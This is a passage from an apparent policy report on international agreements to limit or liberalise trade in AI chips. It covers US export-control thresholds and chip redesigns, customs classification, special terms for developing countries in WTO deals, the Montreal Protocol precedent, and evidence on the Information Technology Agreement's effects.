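Under the rule of October 2023, a chip falls in the top tier, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The second test makes it harder to avoid the first by splitting a design into smaller chips. If a company cut the H100's design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,960, below 4,800, and buyers could order four times as many. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its performance density would still be 19.5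 and it would still need a licence. To escape both tests, the company would have to cut the design into ten pieces, each with a TPP of 1,584. Connecting so many small chips wastes time and power, which makes the evasion much less attractive.

A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

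### Thresholds and the chips redesigned to fall below them

The first rule in the series, issued in October 2022, covered a chip only if its processing score was 4,800 or more and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second condition was included because a fast chip with slow connections was thought to be less useful for training large models. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both conditions. The rule had no density test.

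Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. It reduced the connection speed to 400 gigabytes a second but left the TPP unchanged. Chinese developers lost some efficiency in large training runs but could still buy chips with the full arithmetic performance of the originals.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the 2022 rule by dropping the connection speed criterion and adding one for performance density, which brought the A800 and H800 under control. Nvidia then designed the H20, which kept the H100's large die but had far less processing power. Its total processing performance (TPP) was just below 2,400 and its performance density was below 3.2, so it fell outside even the lower tier.

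The table gives approximate values, calculated from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,990 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,840 | 19.5 | 900 | 4,800 |

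The H20 had only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but its memory bandwidth was about a fifth higher. Running a finished model often depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, so the 2023 thresholds limited the H20 much more for training than for running models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also applied to other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. The government began granting licences that August.

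In January 2026 the United States went further and eased the export terms for a much stronger chip, the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These chips still need a licence for China, but officials now consider applications case by case instead of starting from a presumption of refusal.

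The limits seem to follow existing products rather than an estimate of how much computing power is dangerous. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as another example, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second, so it falls just below both limits. Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes a second, exceeds both.

The 2026 rule also reduces the incentive to redesign chips for China. To qualify, a chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. A product's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received, measured in total TPP. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its quota would be zero. The exporter must also explain any change to a model's specifications since its launch.

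The definition of memory bandwidth is broad for the same reason. Bandwidth to any memory chip, inside or outside the chip's package, counts towards the limit unless it is already included in the chip's connection speed, so a designer cannot lower the score just by moving the memory. The 2022 rule left companies an easy way out by making connection speed a condition for control, and this wording reflects more experience with how they respond.

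### One AI server under both methods

Customs would classify a server with eight H100s, two ordinary processors and the usual memory, storage and network cards under heading 8471, which covers computers. The subheading would probably be 8471 50 (processing units), or 8471 49 if the server arrives as part of a complete system. A server that hosts a newspaper's website would go under the same code.

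The six-digit customs codes that all countries share do not distinguish AI chips from ordinary processors, even when the components are shipped separately. A spare board with an H100 on it would probably be a computer part under 8473 30, the same code as a replacement board for an office computer. The chip alone would belong under 8542 31, which covers processors and controllers "whether or not combined with memories", so the memory stacked around the H100's processor does not change its code. The controller in a washing machine has the same code.

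The American entries easily distinguish the two servers. Each H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800, so the chip falls under 3A090.a and the server containing it under 4A090. An ordinary processor with 64 cores, each performing 64 32-bit operations per cycle at 3 gigahertz, performs about 12.3 trillion operations a second. Its TPP is 12.3 × 32, or roughly 390. The newspaper's server has two of these processors and falls under neither entry.

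The separation may become less clear because Intel has added units for AI arithmetic to its server processors, which raise their scores many times over. A definition based on TPP will cover such a processor once it crosses the threshold, regardless of how its maker labels it. Most people would want a supply limit to work this way, but it could also cover ordinary business servers.

The entries apply a threshold to each chip, regardless of the server's total. The eight H100s together have a TPP of about 127,000. A server with 100 chips of 1,500 each would have a higher total, 150,000, and still fall outside 4A090. A limit on the combined TPP of all chips avoids this. In November 2026, the United States set such a limit, 12 million TPP, on computing power for companies from China and certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts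 that limit at about 750 H100s or H200s, which is consistent with the H100's TPP of 15,840 (12 million ÷ 15,840 is 758).

Customs codes can still be useful in an agreement that limits supply. Participants could borrow the ITA's "ex" and write an entry such as "ex 8542 31: processors with a TPP of 4,800 or more", with matching entries for boards and servers. Trade negotiators have long been willing to put technical limits into a tariff list, as the ITA's entry for microphones shows. Customs officers would use the code to find the shipments they need to look at, then use the description to determine which ones need a licence.

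A customs officer can measure a microphone but cannot determine a chip's TPP by inspecting it. Customs would have to rely on the model number, a list of restricted models or a certificate from the manufacturer. Under the January 2026 terms, an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment to confirm the declared performance. That is practical for a few exporters selling one or two products, but it would be slow if applied to every processor that crosses a border.

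For a tariff-cutting agreement, covering the whole tariff code is the better choice. Removing the duty on all processors does no harm if AI chips are the main concern, and it means customs officers don't have to tell AI chips from other processors.

### Memory, chipmaking equipment and graphics cards

A supply-limiting agreement also has to define the inputs that outsiders would need to make their own chips. Customs code 8542 32 is little help in defining high-bandwidth memory, because it covers all memory chips, including those in cheap phones. In December 2024 the United States put high-bandwidth memory into a new export-control entry, 3A090.c, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes. The entry covers memory with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A stack that delivers 800 gigabytes a second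 from 110 square millimetres has a bandwidth density of about 7.3, so it needs a licence.

The drafters must then decide how to classify memory that a manufacturer has joined to a processor. The United States treats the combined product as a processor and tests it under the other parts of 3A090. Otherwise, a weak chip with fast memory would need a licence because of its memory. Under this rule, however, a buyer might import weak chips and try to remove their memory, so negotiators may also want to limit the memory in finished chips.

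The ITA's product lists do not distinguish chipmaking machines by precision. The 1996 list names machines by what they do, such as dry-etching patterns or projecting circuits onto wafers. The 2015 list uses a single code, 8486 20, for machines that make chips, so ASML's most advanced lithography machine shares a code with a simple one for coarse patterns.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) takes the other approach, with separate technical tests for different machines. For lithography machines that use light of 193 nanometres or more, the first test is the smallest feature they can print:

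smallest feature = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather. A machine that prints through a film of water can reach 1.35, which gives a minimum feature size of 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. A comparable machine without water reaches about 0.93, which gives about 52 nanometres. Only the first is within the 45-nanometre limit, and it needs a licence if it can also align successive layers to within 2.4 nanometres. Machines that use shorter wavelengths, including ASML's most advanced, need a licence regardless of feature size or alignment.

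Such definitions are precise, but many are needed, since a chip factory also uses machines for deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection. In December 2024 the United States added eight entries for memory, chipmaking equipment and related software and technology, and revised eight others, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). In an agreement among many states, engineers from every state would have to agree on each entry.

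The alternative is an end-use control, a licence requirement that depends on what the buyer will do with a product. Equipment of ordinary precision may need a licence if it is going to an advanced factory. This requires a definition of an advanced chip. Holland & Knight (2024) set out the American definition: a logic chip made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or less, or with three-dimensional transistors; a storage chip with 128 or more layers; or a working-memory chip whose memory cells are smaller or more densely packed than set limits. An end-use control is harder to avoid by redesigning the machine, but it depends on the seller knowing what happens inside the buyer's factory, and one building can hold both advanced and older production lines.

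Consumer graphics cards complicate the definition because video games and AI rely on similar arithmetic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card released in October 2022, has a TPP of about 5,300, slightly more than the A100's. The 2022 rule did not cover it because it lacked fast connections to other chips. The 2023 rule exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but only if their TPP is below 4,800. It therefore covered the RTX 4090, and Nvidia produced a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

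The exemption keeps gamers and small studios out of the licensing system, but it depends partly on how the manufacturer advertises the product. A buyer could build a makeshift data centre from a thousand cards advertised for gaming. Negotiators could instead base the exemption on features that data centres need and games mostly do not, such as a large memory or fast connections between chips. A manufacturer could design around those criteria too, but the card would then be less useful for AI, which would still serve the agreement's purpose. A limit on order size would also help, because few gamers need more than one or two cards.

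### Updating the thresholds

Product lists change at very different speeds. The World Customs Organization spent six years on the 2028 edition of the Harmonized System (HS), according to its *HSC Provisionally Adopts the Recommendation for HS 2028 Amendments at 75th Session*. A new code for AI chips would have to wait for a later edition. Participants in the Information Technology Agreement (ITA) first expanded its list after 19 years. To speed up later updates, the 2015 agreement requires a review of the list at least a year before each regular HS amendment, but additions still depend on negotiation.

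The United States can move much faster, because the Bureau of Industry and Security can change its chip controls in a final rule without giving notice or asking for comments first. But such speed can make the rules unstable. The agency's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* revised the chip controls again in January 2025, but the government never enforced it and formally rescinded it in November 2026. Even small changes can come late. Chip designers seeking approval under a rule on manufacturers' checks faced a deadline of 13 April 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved it to 31 December in a notice due for publication on 9 April, four days before the deadline. Other governments in a joint agreement would have to amend their own laws each time the controls changed, and their companies would find it hard to plan.

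A compromise is to write future changes into the original text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories and packaging companies a simpler test than total processing performance (TPP), since they may not know what a customer's design can do. In that version, they could treat a chip as ordinary if it had fewer than 30 billion transistors and certain other conditions were met. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. Companies could see the changes years ahead, and officials did not have to negotiate each one. But chips may not improve at the expected rate.

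Whether to raise or lower the threshold also depends on the agreement's purpose. If participants want to stay a fixed distance ahead of the countries they refuse to supply, they should raise the threshold as their own chips improve. If they want to prevent anyone outside the agreement from training a model above some level of capability, better chips are no reason to raise it, and they may have to lower it as training methods become more efficient. The lower the threshold, the more graphics cards and ordinary servers it will cover, and the harder it will be to keep members in the agreement.

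It would make sense to set definitions and thresholds separately. Participants could fix the formulas by consensus, so that total processing performance (TPP) means the same thing everywhere, and let a technical committee adjust the thresholds once a year by a qualified majority. They would also have to decide what happens if the committee cannot agree. If the old threshold stays in force, members that want strict limits gain from a deadlock, because each new generation of chips brings more products under control. An automatic increase would instead let members with chips to sell loosen the agreement by refusing to compromise.

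## Giving developing countries different terms

Developing countries tend to have higher duties than rich ones, so they give up more when a sectoral agreement sets one rate for everyone. Most WTO agreements therefore offer them easier terms, which trade lawyers call special and differential treatment. In a tariff-cutting agreement, this usually lets a developing country cut its duties later or by less. An agreement to limit the supply of AI chips would have to offer something else, because a poor country's main worry would be getting chips at all.

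### Four ways to soften a tariff cut

Paragraph 11 of the WTO's 2008 draft text for the Doha Round says members were to agree on easier terms for developing countries sector by sector, and gives four examples. Suppose a developing country may charge a duty of up to 20 per cent on imported servers. In a "zero for x" deal, rich participants remove the duty while developing ones cut theirs to an agreed rate, x. If x is 5, the country's ceiling falls to 5 per cent and stays there. With a longer implementation period, the country goes to zero like everyone else, but in, say, five annual cuts of 4 points instead of two of 10. With a later start, the ceiling stays at 20 per cent for a few years before the first cut. With partial product coverage, the country can leave some goods out, so it could remove duties on processors and memory but keep its duty on finished servers.

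Longer phase-out periods and later start dates only postpone the end of duties. That may be enough for a manufacturer that expects to become competitive, but not for a treasury that depends on customs revenue. The other two options let the country keep some duties permanently, which helps the treasury, but local firms keep paying more for computers.

The draft would not have required duty cuts from the least-developed countries, a group of 44 that the United Nations selects by income, health, education and economic vulnerability. They would only have been expected to bind more of their tariffs, which means setting a ceiling on them. For example, a country with no ceiling on its processor tariffs might promise never to charge more than 40 per cent.

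This exemption did not fully protect every least-developed country. Lesotho, for example, belongs to a customs union with South Africa. All the union's members charge the same duties on imports from outside, so cuts by South Africa could bring down Lesotho's duties too. The South Centre (2011), a think tank set up by developing countries, warned that a member with low tariff ceilings could lower the common duty for its whole customs union, and gave South Africa as an example. A footnote in the WTO draft acknowledged the loss of revenue and suggested aid.

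The Malaysian economist Martin Khor thought the exemption would help few countries. Most of the countries it covered were also negotiating trade deals with the European Union, which was asking them to remove duties on 80 per cent of their tariff lines (Khor, *Analysis of the New WTO Agriculture and NAMA Texts*, 2009).

### The electronics proposal

The draft's sixth annex contains proposals for individual sectors. Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and the United States sponsored the electronics proposal. Its product list covers computers, chips and chipmaking machines, along with refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and Christmas tree lights. Participants in the ITA had already freed trade in most computers and chips, so the household goods were the main addition for them. Brazil and South Africa had stayed out of the ITA and would have had to free trade in chips as well.

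The deal would have taken effect if members with 90 per cent of world trade in the products joined. Developed countries would then have removed their duties in three equal annual cuts and developing countries in five. For a sensitive product, a developing country could either have kept a 5 per cent duty or spread the reduction over four more annual cuts, on up to 5 per cent of its tariff lines in either case. Members had not agreed on any of these figures.

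The table applies the proposal to a product with a 20 per cent duty ceiling. It assumes that a country keeping a 5 per cent duty would reach that rate in five equal cuts.

| Annual cut | Developed country | Developing country | Developing country, four extra cuts | Developing country, 5% duty kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13.3% | 16% | 17.8% | 17% |
| Third | 0% | 8% | 13.3% | 11% |
| Fifth | 0% | 0% | 8.9% | 5% |
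| Ninth | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

A country with 400 tariff lines for electronics could use these exceptions for at most 20 of them, or 5 per cent. Some sponsors also wanted to limit the lines with a lasting duty to 5 per cent of the country's electronics imports by value. For a country that imported $2 billion of electronics a year, that limit would have been $100 million. If $150 million of those imports were servers, the country could not have kept its duty on them, even though they might fill a single tariff line. It could still have used the slower schedule, which had no value limit.

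Sponsors in other sectors offered developing countries more. The chemicals proposal would have given them 11 annual cuts instead of 5, and the fish proposal would have let them keep a 5 per cent duty on up to 15 per cent of their tariff lines. But a delay is worth more in electronics, because nine annual cuts span several generations of chips.

### What developing countries have obtained

Neither the ITA nor its 2015 expansion had a general rule for developing countries. Governments negotiated delays product by product. The ITA's standard schedule was four equal tariff cuts between July 1997 and January 2000, but South Korea and Taiwan obtained extra years. The expansion also had four standard cuts, from 2016 to 2019, but China negotiated up to seven years for its most sensitive products and made its last cuts in July 2023. These terms favored countries whose trade the others needed to reach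 the critical mass, whether or not those countries were poor.

The most recent example concerns rules instead of duties. In March 2026, 40 WTO members, counting the EU as one, issued the *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026). The agreement, which is currently outside the WTO's treaties, covers matters such as electronic signatures, paperless customs forms and online payments. It enters into force once 45 members have accepted it.

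Complying with such rules takes laws, software and trained officials. Each developing country may therefore list any provisions it needs more time for and give itself up to five years. It can add two more years if it notifies the other parties at least 120 days before the first period ends and explains what work remains. During that time, nobody can bring a formal dispute against it over those provisions. For a least-developed country, this protection from disputes covers the whole agreement and lasts seven years.

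Under the electronic commerce agreement, developed countries only "agree to facilitate" assistance on mutually agreed terms, and a committee reviews once a year what they have provided. The WTO's 2013 agreement on customs procedures went further by letting developing countries name provisions that they would implement only after they had acquired the capacity with outside help. Under the electronic commerce agreement, developing countries' extra time runs out after seven years even if no help has come.

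### The objection from the NAMA-11

During the Doha Round, the NAMA-11, a group of developing countries named after the talks on non-agricultural market access, resisted sectoral deals most strongly. *Developing Country Coalitions in the WTO Doha Round* (Ismail, 2011) lists ten members: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Namibia, the Philippines, South Africa, Tunisia and Venezuela. Faizel Ismail wrote as a participant, having headed South Africa's delegation to the WTO.

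The group's complaint began with the general formula for cutting industrial tariffs, which the sectoral deals would have come on top of:

final tariff = c × initial tariff ÷ (c + initial tariff).

The coefficient c was 8 for developed countries, and developing countries could choose 20, 22 or 25. A lower coefficient means a deeper cut, and the final tariff is always below c. A developed country's ceiling of 4 per cent would have fallen to 8 × 4 ÷ 12, or 2.7 per cent, a reduction of one-third. With a coefficient of 22, a ceiling of 36 per cent, which was India's average, would have fallen to 22 × 36 ÷ 58, or 13.7 per cent, a reduction of 62 per cent.

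Khor estimated that the average reduction would be about 28 per cent for the EU, the United States and Japan, and about 60 per cent for countries such as India, Brazil and Indonesia. Ministers had promised developing countries "less than full reciprocity" when they launched the round in 2001, but he argued that the draft did the reverse.

After the cuts, India's tariffs would still have been much higher than those of the rich countries. A ceiling of 13.7 per cent is close to the 14.7 per cent India charged on average in 2022, so the formula's main effect would have been to remove India's right to raise duties later. Khor thought that right important because governments may want to protect industries that do not exist yet. Exporters worried instead that the formula would barely change the duties they paid. Peter Mandelson, then the EU's trade commissioner, wanted "real cuts that cut through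 the water and cut flesh", where "water" is the gap between the ceiling and the duty charged. A sectoral deal that cut tariffs to zero would have lowered the duties actually charged.

According to Khor, the United States insisted that China, India and Brazil join at least one or two sectoral deals, from a list that included chemicals, industrial machinery and electronics. He described this as compulsory participation in a voluntary initiative. Ismail recounts that the NAMA-11 made a similar objection in May 2008, when the chairman's text linked the tariff formula to sectoral deals.

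Another objection was that zero tariffs might not open rich countries' markets. Kallummal, in *NAMA Negotiations under the WTO*, warned that if developing countries copied the ITA without dealing with other barriers, they would open their own markets without gaining access to others. For example, a producer of network equipment might pay no duty in Europe but still face safety tests it could not afford.

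The proponents replied that the largest developing countries had outgrown their special treatment. Michael Punke, the US ambassador to the WTO, told reporters from the Third World Network, an advocacy group based in Malaysia, that members had to accept responsibility commensurate with their "role in the global economy". He denied that this was a dispute between developed and developing countries in general. Gulf Times' *Serious risk of failure in world trade talks* noted that the United States took the opposite side in the agriculture debate, which weakened its argument about responsibility.

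Easier terms probably could not have settled the Doha dispute over sectoral deals. After meetings among 11 members, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, a trade diplomat told the Third World Network that the gaps were still "extremely wide". The Inquirer's *2011 Doha trade deal in ‘serious doubt’* reports that the WTO's director-general, Pascal Lamy, said in April 2011 that the gap was political and that redesigning the sectoral deals would not bridge it. A few extra years or exempt products help a government that wants to join and needs to reassure its industries, but China, India and Brazil disputed that they owed the concession at all.

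### Who counts as developing

The WTO does not define "developing country". Each member declares its own status, although others may refuse to accept the claim in a particular negotiation. In 2019 the United States proposed ending special treatment in future negotiations for any member that belonged to the OECD or the G20, that the World Bank classed as high-income, or that had at least 0.5 per cent of world goods trade. Members did not adopt the proposal, but Brazil, South Korea and Singapore said around that time that they would forgo special treatment in future negotiations.

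On 23 September 2025, Premier Li Qiang announced that China would not seek new special and differential treatment in current or future WTO negotiations. China still calls itself a developing country and keeps the terms it already has. The pledge removes one of the main points of dispute from a future tariff deal on chips, though it does not oblige China to join one.

Some countries and campaigners fear that the change will extend beyond China. After WTO ministers failed to agree on the main issues in March 2026, the Third World Network published a warning from civil-society groups that the push to reform the organisation could weaken its commitment to development.

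Negotiators have avoided the question by setting terms for specific countries or groups of countries. The 2008 draft stated that it created no new categories of members, but it set separate terms for countries with less than 0.1 per cent of world trade, countries with few bound tariffs, and recent members such as China and Saudi Arabia. It also included a clause just for Oman. An agreement on AI chips would need similar measurable criteria, such as computing power per person, because developing-country status is a poor guide to which countries lack chips. The United Arab Emirates, for example, claims that status at the WTO and is building one of the world's largest AI data-centre sites.

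### The Montreal Protocol

The closest precedent for giving developing countries easier terms in an agreement that limits supply is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean circuit boards.

The protocol was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least 11 parties with two-thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986 had ratified it. Enough parties had ratified it by then, including the United States, Japan and members of the European Community, but China and India had not. They used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators.

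Developing countries could delay their obligations by ten years if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year. China and India together had roughly 1.9 billion people, so this limit would have let them use about 570,000 tonnes a year, half of what the world had consumed in 1986. Growth in their consumption could have cancelled out much of the rich countries' cuts.

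China and India wanted money and technology before they would join the Montreal Protocol. The parties agreed in London in 1990 to set up a fund, with 160 million dollars for the first three years and up to 80 million more if additional countries joined. China ratified in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra cost of redesigning a refrigerator factory to use another coolant. Donors and recipients hold seven seats each on its executive committee, and a decision that goes to a vote needs a majority in both groups. Rich countries have since paid in more than 4 billion dollars.

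The London amendment also acknowledged that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on this help. A country that received too little could notify the others, who would decide what to do before starting any non-compliance action against it. The electronic commerce agreement has no equivalent provision.

Parties to the Montreal Protocol stopped importing the chemicals it restricted from non-parties in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They also banned imports from non-parties of certain products containing the chemicals, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could be exempted from these bans by showing that it met the protocol's limits. Developing countries ended almost all production and consumption of CFCs by 2010, 14 years after rich countries. Every member of the United Nations has joined the protocol.

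The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries more time to comply and money to help them do so, and it penalized countries that stayed out. A chip agreement could copy all three measures, but they would not work as well as they did for CFCs. CFCs had substitutes, and a factory that had switched to one had little reason to switch back. A developer who is refused chips has no other way to train a large model, so the demand for chips remains. A fund for computing power would also have to keep paying, because AI chips become outdated within a few years.

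The trade ban would also have less effect. In 1993 the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided that they could not extend their trade ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards, because customs officers could not tell how the goods had been made. An AI model trained on forbidden chips raises the same problem, and it can cross a border without passing through customs.

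The largest difference is that the parties to the Montreal Protocol wanted every country to join, because CFCs from any country damaged the ozone layer above all of them, and they could pay reluctant countries to do so. If a chip agreement is meant to keep AI chips from China, its members have nothing to offer China for joining. The precedent fits better if all members accept the same limit, for example on the largest training runs, and the agreement has to persuade countries with little computing power that the limit will not keep them poor.

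### Where AI computing power is, and what countries without it want

AI computing capacity is distributed very unequally among countries. In a 2025 study of 500 AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that about 75 per cent of the machines' combined performance was located in the United States and 15 per cent in China. These shares are approximate because the study covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of world capacity. Researchers at Oxford University counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI that year, while more than 150, including most of those in Africa, had none.

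Renting chips abroad makes up for only part of this. A company in Ghana that rents chips in Ireland pays in foreign currency, must follow the export rules of the chips' country of origin, and may lose access if those rules change.

Developing countries have asked mainly for money and access. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali called for a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent, raised from public, private and charitable sources. In July 2025, the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for AI governance centred on the United Nations and for fairer access to the technology for poorer countries. In New Delhi in February 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a global fund with a target of $3 billion to help developing countries with skills, data and affordable computing power.

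Even if the UN fund spent all 3 billion dollars on buildings and equipment, it could pay for fewer than 30 sites of 5 megawatts each, at the WTO's figure of more than 100 million dollars per site. Together they would have less than 150 megawatts of power, compared with 1,200 megawatts for the data-centre campus that OpenAI and its partners planned in Abilene, Texas, in 2025.

### Easier terms in a chip agreement

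A supply-limiting agreement could guarantee each member a minimum number of chips, much as the Montreal Protocol allowed 0.3 kilograms per person. Suppose the minimum is 100 H100s per million people. Kenya, with about 55 million people, could buy 5,500. They would carry out about 1.9 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed. India could buy 145,000, enough for about 5 × 10^26 operations in the same time. Iceland, with 400,000 people, could buy 40, enough to fill five servers.

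An allowance per person gives small countries too little compute to be useful and the largest enough to train very capable models. A flat minimum for each country would help the small ones, but countries could then pool their allowances. Twenty countries with 5,000 chips each could build a cluster of 100,000. Negotiators may want to permit this for a shared research centre but not for a single company that has rented all 20 allowances, so the agreement would need a rule about who controls the chips. It should also state the minimum in total processing performance (TPP) instead of a number of chips, and set a date for reviewing it.

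Giving developing countries more time to comply is riskier in this kind of agreement than in a tariff deal. If a country keeps its duty on servers for five more years, its trading partners lose some sales, but if it can wait five years to license re-exports of AI chips, smugglers can send chips through its ports in the meantime. Members could let poor countries postpone tasks such as keeping a national register of chips, but ask them to control re-exports from the first day. Other members could pay in advance for the customs officers and software this requires.

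Guaranteed access would give countries a reason to accept these duties. Members could promise to decide on a licence for a compliant country within, say, 30 days, to refuse one only on grounds listed in the agreement, and to offer terms no worse than those they give one another. As in the Montreal Protocol, they could extend these promises to non-parties that follow the rules. But a licence does not oblige Nvidia to sell. When chips are scarce, manufacturers tend to serve their largest customers first, and a small country with a valid licence could wait a long time. To keep the promise in a shortage, the exporting governments would have to reserve part of the output. This would be a much larger intervention than licensing, and their own companies would probably oppose it.

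Shared facilities would avoid some of these difficulties. India's government already runs a national version, the IndiaAI Mission, which by late 2025 had arranged for private data centres to offer researchers and start-ups more than 38,000 AI chips at a subsidised price of about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. A group of countries could do the same with a regional centre, which would also be easier to inspect than many small sites. Rich countries might prefer to pay for time on chips in their own territory, since they could cut off a user who broke the rules, but recipients would want the chips on their own soil to avoid that risk.

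The ozone fund's voting rule could narrow this disagreement. If donors and recipients had equal votes on who gets computing time, donors could not withdraw it over an unrelated dispute. Donors would probably still insist on being able to suspend a user immediately if they suspected a dangerous training run, and the committee would then decide whether to restore access.

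## What tariff-cutting agreements for IT products have achieved

*Peeling Away the Layers* (Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn, 2018) describes the Information Technology Agreement (ITA) as the only agreement to have removed duties on a large group of products almost worldwide. The ITA is therefore the best evidence of what a tariff-cutting agreement on AI chips could do. Trade in the products it covers has grown enormously, but that alone is weak evidence of the agreement's effect, since people would have bought more computers and phones after 1997 without it.

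### Members and trade covered

The ITA started with 29 participants, counting each EU country separately, and had 84 by April 2026, according to the WTO. The 2015 Expansion has grown more slowly, from 53 participants to 56. Joining takes work for a small administration. The WTO reports that in November 2025, Timor-Leste and Laos told other governments how they had organised task forces to coordinate their ministries and identified priority products for their schedules.

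According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Semiconductors & the World Trade Organization* (2020), participants in the Information Technology Agreement (ITA) account for more than 97 per cent of trade in the products it covers, up from 93 per cent in 1997. Chips were the largest category in 2015, with 32 per cent of trade under the ITA.

Estimates of the value of this trade vary widely. The WTO's *The effects of trade liberalization under the ITA* (2017) puts trade in the original products at 1.7 trillion dollars a year by 2015, and the Semiconductor Industry Association puts trade in the 201 products of the Expansion at 1.3 trillion. Chochua and Iodice estimate that exports of the original products reached 2 trillion dollars in 2020, more than a tenth of world goods exports. DIGITALEUROPE's *Delivering on digital trade at MC14* (2026) cites a study by the secretariat of APEC,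 the Asia-Pacific economic forum, that puts trade in 2022 at 3.8 trillion dollars for the original products and 2.5 trillion for the added ones.

Growth cannot explain the difference, because at the 6.2 per cent a year that the APEC study reports, 2 trillion dollars in 2020 would have become less than 2.3 trillion in 2022. The studies probably count ITA trade differently. Many ITA products make up only part of a six-digit customs code, the most detailed level in world trade statistics, so analysts have to count the whole code or guess the products' share of it.

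The duties removed were small compared with the trade covered. The Semiconductor Industry Association cites an estimate that the Expansion saves 13.8 billion dollars a year in tariffs, about 1 per cent of the 1.3 trillion dollars in trade it covers. Some products benefited much more, such as multi-component chips, which had faced duties of up to 25 per cent because customs officers usually classified them as parts of other equipment.

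The association also notes that US import prices for computers and chips fell by 96 per cent between 1996 and 2015. Tariff cuts can account for very little of this, since removing even a 25 per cent duty directly lowers a price by at most a fifth. Most of the fall must have come from better technology.

### Separating the agreement's effect from the boom

A 2009 study by Mann and Liu found that countries imported 14 per cent more ITA goods after joining than countries outside the WTO did. Its data ended in 2003, before many later members joined, and it treated all ITA goods as a single product.

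Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn followed trade in individual products from 1996 to 2012. The ITA covered only about half of IT products, so they could compare trade in the covered products with trade in similar ones it left out. Cheaper shipping or a general boom in electronics should have increased trade in both groups, so if trade in the covered products grew faster after a country joined, the agreement is a more likely cause.

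Researchers found that each percentage point off a duty raised imports by 0.7 per cent, and that removing the duty completely added another 13 per cent. By these estimates, cutting a duty from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would raise imports of the product by about 3 per cent, while cutting it to zero would raise them by about 17 per cent. The extra gain from reaching zero probably arises because customs officers inspect duty-free shipments less often, which saves traders time and paperwork. This gain was larger for components than for finished goods, which matters for chips because they may cross several borders before they reach a user.

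This is strong evidence by the standards of trade economics, though the size of the effect depends on the method. In some other models, the ITA's effect on developing countries' imports weakens or disappears once economists control more fully for the barriers each country faces with all its trading partners.

Chochua and Iodice compared the Expansion's 201 products with others that companies had proposed but negotiators left out. They estimate that market access, meaning how easily foreign exporters can sell a product in a country, improved by 4 to 6 per cent. They attribute 30 per cent of this gain to lower duties, 24 per cent to greater certainty about future duties and 46 per cent to many countries acting at once. Members' import prices were on average about 1.4 per cent lower than they would have been without the Expansion.

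The comparison is imperfect because trade in the excluded products might have grown more slowly anyway. Governments may have kept those products off the list to protect weak industries. Negotiators had suspended the talks in 2013 over which products to cover, particularly LCD panels and machine tools. Chochua and Iodice control for many differences between the covered and excluded products, but probably not all of them.

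Cheaper equipment may also have helped people get online. Ma, Shen and Fang (2025) compared countries that joined the ITA at different times between 1995 and 2015, and found that joining increased internet use, especially in developing countries. However, many of these countries joined while entering the WTO, when they often opened their telecommunications markets too, so the increase is hard to attribute to the tariff cuts alone.

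### Late joiners, outsiders and India

Gnutzmann-Mkrtchyan and Henn identify 28 "passive" members of the ITA, which joined in pursuit of other goals. Thirteen joined as part of entering the WTO, and fifteen because they were joining the EU or negotiating a trade agreement with the United States. Several were sceptical of the ITA. These countries are useful for research because they did not join in expectation of an electronics boom.

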